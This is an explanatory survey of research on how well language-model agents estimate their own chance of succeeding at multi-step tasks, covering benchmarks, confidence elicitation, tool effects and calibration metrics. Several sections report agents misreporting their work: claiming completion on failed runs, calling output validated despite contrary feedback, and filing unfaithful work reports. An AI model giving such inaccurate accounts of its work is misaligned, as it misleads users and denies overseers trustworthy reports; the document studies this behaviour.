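# Calibration of language-model agents' judgments of their own task success

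## What it means for an agent to judge its own success

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Whoever assigns the task can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, and its answer, a probability between 0 and 1, is called a success estimate. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the agent succeeds. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it rates at 70% succeed. Current agents usually succeed less often than they estimate.

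One failed repair illustrates most aspects of the problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software repositories. One task was to fix the search code of Open Library, an online book catalogue, which left out an identifier. The agent submitted a one-line patch that added the missing field to the list of those to fetch. A reviewer built on the same model noted that the patch matched the way neighbouring identifiers worked and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The patch failed the benchmark's tests. A second reviewer, told to look for bugs, gave it 25% because the program would now fetch the field, but the function that shapes the output would still drop it.

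### Runs, labels and base rates

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final message. During a run, the agent makes tool calls, which are requests to something outside the model, such as to open a file, run a command or click a button. When the run ends, an outside check gives it a success label of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The base rate is the share of runs labeled 1, and overconfidence is the average success estimate minus the base rate, when that difference is positive.

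An agent's estimate of its own success means little until someone has defined success. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps, and counted a task as solved only if every step passed. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in their November 2026 results, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved the whole task in 18.5% of its runs. A 55% estimate of success would therefore be about right for a typical step but far too high for a typical task.

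The label can also depend on evidence that the agent never had. In the same benchmark, a Claude Fable 5.1 agent wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but got the size of floats, which are boxes that text flows around, wrong. The public tests contained 2 float layouts, while the hidden tests contained 22.

The base rate depends on the model and on its harness, the program around the model that decides which tools it has and how it uses them. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had agents operate simulated robot arms through 13 different interfaces. Changing only the interface raised the success rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, from 45% to 81%. A model that estimates its chances from the task description, without knowing its harness, leaves out a factor that can change its success rate this much.

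### Before, during and after

There are three points at which to ask for an estimate, and each serves a different decision.

Before the run, the agent has the task description and perhaps a look at the materials. Kaddour and colleagues let it read the repository at this stage but not execute or change anything. The decision is whether to start or give the work to someone else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) lets the model accept or decline a coding contract that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure. Accepting makes sense only if the chance of success is above 50%. A model that believes its chance is 80% when it is actually 40% will accept and lose an average of 20 cents per contract, even if it reasons faultlessly from its estimate to its choice.

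An agent can judge its own success during a run, using the partial record so far, to help decide whether to continue, stop early or call a person. It can also judge the finished product to help decide whether to accept it or send it for review.

More information does not necessarily bring an agent's estimate closer to the truth. Kaddour and colleagues introduce their study with an example in which an engineer wants an error in a login service fixed. The estimated chance of success is 72% before any code is written, 78% partway through and 92% after the patch is complete. A reviewer looking for bugs lowers it to 85%, but the patch fails.

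### The quantity being estimated

Kaddour and colleagues write the target as P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

Here t is the task, M is the underlying model and I is the information available when the model is asked. The three moments differ only in I, which is a task description, a partial run or a finished patch. The definition requires only that the judge share a base model with the agent that does the work. The judge may have a different prompt and see different information, as the Open Library reviewers did.

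Before a run, this probability is the share of attempts that would succeed if the same agent tried the same task many times. Agents' results do vary between attempts. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon solved its task in 10.1% of its runs, yet it solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. After a run, the patch either works or doesn't, and an estimate of 85% reflects only the judge's incomplete information. Only a comparison of many such estimates with their labels can show miscalibration.

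The definition extends an older one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied two probabilities. P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, and its true value is defined as the share of the model's own sampled answers that are correct. P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is right. P(IK) resembles an agent's estimate before a run, and P(True) resembles its estimate afterwards. The agent version adds a sequence of edits, commands and test results between question and answer, any of which can go wrong, in an environment that responds to the agent's actions.

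Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that a model that predicts P(IK) well may have learned how hard questions are in general, without learning anything about itself. The same caveat applies to agents. An estimate that reflects only task difficulty can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it gives the same number to every run of one task, so it cannot help anyone choose between two patches for the same bug.

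Success also differs from feasibility. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues define a task as feasible in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) if its requirements and environment permit a warranted completion. A request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed is infeasible for any agent. A feasible task can still be beyond a particular agent's abilities, so an agent may be right that a bug is fixable but badly wrong about its own chance of fixing it.

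### Two ways for an estimate to be good

Calibration concerns the level of the estimates. Discrimination concerns their order: do the runs that succeed get higher numbers than the runs that fail?

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 30 succeed. If it gives every run a 30% chance of success, its calibration is perfect, because 30% of the runs with that estimate succeed. But it has no discrimination, so its estimates can't help a reviewer with time to check ten patches decide which ten to pick. Now suppose it gives 95% to each of the 30 successes and 85% to each of the 70 failures. These estimates rank every success above every failure, but they are far too high. They average 88% against a base rate of 30%, so the agent is overconfident by 58 percentage points.

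The second agent is much more useful if someone has its past record. A simple correction can then map 95% to "will work" and 85% to "won't". No correction can make the first agent's numbers distinguish successes from failures if they don't already. This is why Barkan and colleagues report overconfidence and discrimination separately, and why a method can "improve calibration" without making the agent any better at telling its good runs from its bad ones.

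### Activations, stated confidence and the word "done"

A model's stated confidence is the number it writes when someone asks how likely it is to succeed. Two other things are easy to mistake for it.

A model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, may encode information about whether it succeeds at a task. A probe is a small classifier that can be trained to predict success from those values. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the outcomes of Bash, SQL and Python tasks from the activations of three open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their methods beat baselines that relied on the generated text, so information about success can be present inside a model without appearing in its output. This does not show that the model uses that information when it states a probability.

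The other is the completion claim, the sentence "the task is complete" in the agent's final message. Some agents write it whether or not they succeeded, so it can't always be read as an estimate of 100%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success". Advani left them out of the analysis, which was reasonable because an answer that never changes doesn't show how the agent judged its work.

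Even where agents' claims of success do vary, they may be only weak evidence of success. In the 2,157 final reports that Zeng and colleagues labelled, steps that an agent reported as complete, with no shortcoming named, had succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 35% for all steps. The difference varied by model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the success rate was 74% for steps reported this way and 57% for all steps, while for Grok 4.7 the rates were 18% and 14%.

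An agent may falsely report success for several reasons, one of which is that it misjudged its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables and said they would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every SQL statement because each one began with a comment. The agent investigated only after the user complained.

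An agent may also have the correct information and still report something else. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, describes a case in which Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched. Chen and colleagues measured a related gap on deliberately blocked tasks. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it also declined the task in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 26.

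An agent may also claim success without having judged it at all. In robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge then looked at the final camera frames that the agent had already received, and recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as failures. For Codex, the judge was the same model with an empty context. The agents had made most of the claims without looking at the scene again. They had the evidence and the ability to interpret it, but apparently nothing prompted them to do so.

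Behaviour alone rarely shows which cause was at work. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models in simulated houses on whether the world had reached the goal state and, separately, on whether the agent ended with a correct report. Two models each reached the goal about 40% of the time, but their scores differed by 19.7 points when the report also had to be correct. The researchers explicitly decline to infer an internal cause from such mismatches.

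Unlike studies of calibration, studies of honest reporting therefore compare an agent's report with the evidence the agent had. In an example from *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), an agent whose test runner crashed is not justified in reporting that "the tests pass". *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradict it, so failure on held-out tests is not enough. Using a similar standard, Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. That figure is not a rate of overconfidence, since an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and misdescribe work that succeeded. Calibration concerns the agent's judgment of its success, and the clearest way to elicit that judgment is to ask for it as a number.

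### How reward shapes these models

Explanations of overconfidence and several of its remedies depend on how the underlying models were trained. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, the response is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes two main sources of this score for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a deterministic checker, such as a set of unit tests or a theorem prover.

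Outcome-based reward depends only on the final result. *RLFR* (2025) defines it using a verifier that returns 1 or 0 for the whole response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that such training led models to produce long chains of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1's rewards came from rules such as matching a known answer or executing code, with an additional reward for format. Process supervision instead scores each step. With agents, the outcome arrives late, often after dozens of exchanges with the environment. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell which steps earned the reward.

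*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead samples a group of attempts at the same task. It computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, and training makes the tokens of successes more likely and those of failures less likely. GRPO limits the change by capping how much any one update can gain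 from shifting a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however wrong the runs were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any group with equal scores. Stated confidence doesn't affect the advantage either. If one of the six failed runs above ended with "I am certain this works" and another with "I doubt this works", both would receive −0.58.

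## From confidence in single answers to confidence in whole tasks

Researchers first studied how well models judge their own answers to short-answer questions, because these are easy to ask and mark. The methods and some of the findings also apply to agents, but several assumptions that hold for trivia questions don't hold for agents' tasks.

### Three ways to get a confidence

The first way is to read token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a multiple-choice question labels its options A, B and C, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that option. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in July 2022 with models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were well calibrated across a wide range of tests. The results depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers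 replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is very likely to come next, even if its reasoning was weak. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, encountered this problem and reports its token-probability results only with a warning about it. The problem is probably worse for agents, which write far more text before their final message.

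The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained models to express their confidence on arithmetic problems in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) studied how to elicit confidence from models trained on human feedback, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) evaluated stated confidence more widely. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evaluations in this line of work as showing moderate overconfidence. For the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two methods, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher. But stated numbers are coarse. On one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the numbers from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%.

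The third way is to sample several answers and see how many agree. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model is asked five times who the third US president was, and answers Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. Agreement would put the confidence in Jefferson at 40%. Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the model all five answers and asked for the probability that a particular one was right. This improved the model's judgment on short answers but helped less with code and worked mathematics.

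Agreement between a model's answers is also a poor measure of confidence when many different answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, but two of its answers would match only 1% of the time.

### Knowing in advance, and looking back

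Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), their chance of answering a question correctly, using 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. They measured these predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a question it usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The largest model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage.

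The ranking of the estimates transferred to unfamiliar tasks better than their absolute values, which were often badly calibrated, usually by being too low. Training on a wider mix of tasks that still excluded grade-school maths problems raised the AUROC on those problems from 0.624 to 0.752, but turned underconfidence on them into overconfidence. Anyone who fits a success predictor on one kind of agent task will probably need to recheck its calibration on another.

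Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. This is directly relevant to agents that review their own work. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it judges valid, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

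In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues compared people with four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonnet and Haiku). Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that both groups initially overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia, predicting football results and identifying sketches. After doing the tasks, only the people adjusted their estimates. Cash gives the example of a person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. This is the most extreme case in the account. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the same sketches, about as many as people did.

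### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and documented it in people in the 1970s.

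The LifeEval test is designed to isolate the effect of difficulty on confidence. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, stated confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points between the two margins, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

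If a model's estimates of its own success change too little with task difficulty, they will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, even if the model doesn't generally overestimate its success. So measured overconfidence depends on the test as well as the model. Many agent benchmarks are hard by design, and some of the overconfidence researchers measure on them would probably shrink on easier tasks.

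The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and five of them are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the other six. But difficulty is easy to judge in LifeEval, because a 1-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a July 2026 experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models recognised the hardest problems as hard, but that below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success.

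### How often current models guess

The broadest evidence on the models of autumn 2026 concerns what they do when they lack an answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts 3,000 open questions to each model and lets it decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

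The rate varies widely between models. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At high effort, it was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Knowing more facts does not by itself make a model guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the standings after the benchmark's October update, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on only 11% of the questions it couldn't answer. Combined with its net score of 54, this implies that it got only about 59% right, but its net score was higher because it declined so often.

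Guessing rates can also change quickly between model generations. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Those two figures come from an older set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model might answer even when it puts its chance of being right at 20%, so a guess doesn't prove overconfidence. The rate does show that users can't rely on a model to decline when it is unsure. Likewise, they can't rely on an agent to hold back a patch when it is unsure the patch works.

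### What changes when the model acts

Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent that is 98% reliable per step has a 0.98^50 ≈ 0.364 chance of completing it. If it believes it is 99% reliable per step, it would estimate that chance as 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605. An error of one percentage point per step, which would be barely noticeable on a trivia test, becomes an error of 24 points for the whole task.

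This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents do repair mistakes, and if this one fixed half of its errors, its effective reliability per step would be 0.99 and its chance of success 0.61. Failures also cluster, because some tasks are hard throughout and others easy. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step in *Multi-step SWE* independently at its average rate of 56.8%, it would have finished even the shortest tasks, with five steps, only 6% of the time. It actually finished 18.5% of tasks across all lengths. Multiplying step confidences can therefore be badly wrong in either direction, so it is safer to ask the agent how confident it is in the whole task.

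An agent's task also usually has many correct solutions. Two patches for the same bug may both work and have almost no lines in common, so counting agreement requires some way to compare what the patches do. Token probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of a long run is the product of thousands of token probabilities, so it is tiny for every run and mainly reflects how typical the wording and steps are for the model.

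An agent often can't see the check that decides success. The answer to a trivia question depends on the question alone, but a coding agent has to judge both whether its program does what the task seems to require and whether the hidden tests require the same thing. If it puts the first at 90%, and the second at 80% given the first, its success estimate should be 72%. An agent that makes only the first judgment will be overconfident even if it judges its own code perfectly.

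Agents' stated confidence still carries some information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for it, and under all three the agents' confidence exceeded their success rate. The numbers were useful for ranking but not as probabilities. The paper suggests that the agents were overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to instead of criticising them, but the comparison did not test this explanation.

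### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

Agents also receive evidence from their tools while they work, and the kind of tool seems to affect how sure they become. Xuan and colleagues examined this in a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters. They compared the model when it answered from memory, when a prompt told it that it could use a tool, and when it had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was search for two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for three sets of maths problems.

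They measured the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions that all three set-ups got wrong, so the comparison does not depend on which questions each set-up failed.

| Questions (tool) | Measure | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ (search) | Confidence when wrong | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| | Accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
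| HotpotQA (search) | Confidence when wrong | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| | Accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 (Python) | Confidence when wrong | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| | Accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 (Python) | Confidence when wrong | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| | Accuracy | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| MATH-500 (Python) | Confidence when wrong | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| | Accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |

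Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the Python interpreter lowered it. Both differences between the model without a tool and the trained agent were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A Python interpreter reports syntax errors and crashes, so the agent sees at least some of its failures. Code that runs can still be wrong, but it has passed a test it could have failed. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then mistake the presence of results for evidence that its answer is right, especially when a passage shares words with the query, and treat having searched as enough checking. This explanation fits an earlier finding in *SMARTCAL* (2024) that a model tended to state 80% confidence whenever it used search.

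The explanation is plausible, but the pilot study can't establish it. The study tested search only on factual questions and Python only on maths, so the subject may account for part of the difference. Giving the same agent both tools on the same questions would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. The model was also small, and Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with scale.

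"More overconfident" here also refers only to confidence in wrong answers. On NQ, the model without search was right 15.5% of the time and 87.9% confident when wrong. If it was about as confident in its other answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent's average calibration error on the same questions was 53 points. Search raised accuracy so much that it probably brought confidence and accuracy closer together overall, while making the remaining errors harder to spot. The reverse happened on MATH-500, where merely prompting the model to use Python lowered its confidence in wrong answers by 6 points and its accuracy by 15. Even the trained Python agents were still 87% to 89% confident when wrong.

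Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to state better calibrated confidence. For someone who only reads an agent's estimate, their explanation suggests asking whether the tools would have revealed a failure. Code can fail silently too, as in the database repair described earlier.

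## Measuring whether success estimates are any good

Measuring calibration takes many runs, each with an estimate and an outcome. The order of the work matters, because some choices bias the result if someone makes them after seeing the outcomes:

1. Decide what counts as success, including for runs that crash or hit a limit.
2. Run the agent several times on each task.
3. Record its estimates at moments fixed in advance.
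4. Compute the metrics.
5. Put intervals on them by resampling tasks, not runs.

### Fixing the label

Most coding benchmarks label a patch by running tests on it, and a wrong patch can pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some SWE-bench tests never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 20%. The two rates come from different patches and different checks, and the added tests were themselves too strict in 53 of 500 tasks.

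These two kinds of error distort measured calibration in opposite directions. Suppose an agent's estimates average 60% and its patches pass the tests in 50% of runs, so it looks overconfident by 10 points. If a fifth of the passing patches are wrong, the true success rate is 40% and the agent is overconfident by 20 points. If the tests instead reject valid patches in a tenth of all runs, the true rate is 60% and the agent isn't overconfident on average.

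Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests the agent could see while it worked, along with every skipped test, error and timeout. If the agent has already run the tests that determine whether it succeeded, its estimate after the run shows little about its judgment. The test program also needs checking. In one early set-up for repairing PHP, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

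Unfinished runs also need a label. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ran Gemma 4 31B 500 times on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In 192 runs the agent produced output that the program couldn't parse, 145 runs hit the step limit, and only 163 reached an outcome. The runs that hit the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests that their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Scoring only the finished runs would therefore leave out many of the cases where the agent was most likely to be overconfident. Raghu and colleagues exclude the malformed runs and treat the outcome of those that hit the limit as unknown. For someone who needs the work done, malformed runs and runs that hit the limit are both failures, provided the agent will face the same limit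 in real use.

### Repeating each task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed collections of runs in which the same model had tried the same task several times. Repeats make it possible to hold the task fixed and ask whether the estimates separate the attempts that worked from those that didn't. Only tasks with at least one success and one failure help to answer this. If the agent's chance of success on a task is q and it makes r attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

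1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. In the study's three main collections, only about 22% to 28% of model-task pairs had both outcomes, so a study that compares successes and failures on the same task needs many more tasks than it can use in the comparison.

### Fixing the moments

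Estimates during a run should come at points identifiable at the time, such as the tenth turn. Some studies instead use fractions of the finished run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reads its signals at every 10% of each run's length, from 0% to 100%. Nobody can do this while a run is in progress, because at turn 5 nobody knows whether it will last 20 turns or 100.

Fractional checkpoints can also inflate the score. The 25% mark is turn 5 of a 20-turn run and turn 25 of a 100-turn run, so any signal that grows with the number of turns reveals the final length, which helps predict failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that predicts failure from the sequence of an agent's activities. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

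When estimates are scored at fixed turns, the later scores leave out runs that have already ended. In one collection, 79,929 runs were available at turn 2 and 35,554 at turn 20, so a change in the score between those turns may reflect only which runs were left. Comparing the same runs at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

### Three metrics and three agents

Let p_i be the estimate for run i, y_i its outcome (1 or 0) and N the number of runs. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs with similar estimates, often into ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between estimate and success rate. With n_m runs in bin m,

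ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |success rate in bin m − average estimate in bin m|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is q and the agent states p, its expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q.

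AUROC looks at every pair made up of one successful and one failed run. A pair counts as a win if the success has the higher estimate and as half a win if the two are tied:

AUROC = (wins + ½ · ties) / (successes × failures)

Suppose three agents each make 100 runs, and 30 of each agent's runs succeed.

| Agent | Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 on every run | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
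| B | 0.3 on every run | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 on 40 runs, of which 24 succeed; 0.1 on 60 runs, of which 6 succeed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Agent C has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 24 × 54 = 1,296 of them, and 708 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 ≈ 0.79.

A low ECE alone is weak evidence that an agent's estimates are good, because an agent can achieve one by repeating the base rate. Agent B does this, like the 30% agent described earlier, and its ECE is as good as C's. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) makes this point about a training experiment in which an agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare.

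The Brier score separates B from C because it also reflects how well the estimates distinguish between runs. It equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared calibration error minus the resolution, which measures how far success rates differ between groups of runs with different estimates. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three agents. Agent A's score is 0.25 higher than this because of its calibration error, and agent C's is 0.06 lower because of its resolution.

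A high AUROC alone doesn't show that an agent's estimates are good either. The agent described earlier, which gave 95% to its 30 successes and 85% to its 70 failures, has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.51, worse than agent A's.

A Brier score also has to be compared with a baseline. An agent that always gives the base rate b as its estimate scores b(1 − b), which is 0.21 when 30% of runs succeed and 0.09 when 10% do. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore much better than the baseline in the first case but slightly worse in the second.

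### Pooled AUROC mostly compares different tasks

Studies usually compute AUROC over runs of many tasks mixed together. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split this pooled AUROC into two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_within is the AUROC over pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task:

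w = Σ_u (P_u · N_u) / (Σ_u P_u · Σ_u N_u)

Here P_u and N_u are the numbers of failed and successful runs for each combination u of model and task.

Their example uses two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent tried each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor doesn't look at the individual attempts and gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second 10%. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Its AUROC within each task is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same estimate.

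The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs. In 18 of them, the success and the failure come from the same task, so the pair is a tie. In 81 of the other 82, the success belongs to the easier task. The formula therefore gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90.

As the number of tasks grows, the share of pairs that come from the same task, w, becomes very small. If one model makes the same number of attempts at each of K tasks, w is at most 1/K, and it is lower still if the model always succeeds or always fails at some of them. In two single-model collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks.

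One test used a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model fails the same task, without using any information from the run itself. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. Published failure predictors often report pooled scores between 0.85 and 0.94, so a predictor can reach that range without detecting anything about how a run is going.

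The oracle needs past outcomes, but cruder information about tasks also yields a high AUROC. In a collection covering 17 models and ten domains, the benchmark's own difficulty tiers and domain labels reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826. The pattern also appears outside coding agents. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct, and got an AUROC of 0.873 without reading any of the solutions.

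Pooled AUROC is still the right measure for estimates made before a run, which are meant to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Someone deciding whether to stop a run or which of two patches to keep needs the within-task AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUROC was close to 0.5 for the early monitors they tested, and that label errors were too rare to explain the gap between the within-task and pooled scores.

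With only one attempt per task, w is zero and nobody can measure the within-task part. Bulut recommends comparing the estimates with a baseline that uses only the question. If the estimates don't beat the baseline, there is no evidence that they reflect anything about the attempt.

Bulut also warns that an oracle that scores each run by the success rate of the *other* attempts at its task will rank every failure above every success within that task. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 3/9 and each failure gets 4/9, so the within-task AUROC is exactly 0. The reference point for a score with no information about the attempt is still 0.5.

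### Step depth

Another confound appears when an agent gives an estimate at every step and the evaluation treats each step as a separate observation. Hathidara tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Before any training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.740 over all steps. A baseline that only counted steps and gave later ones a lower score reached 0.817.

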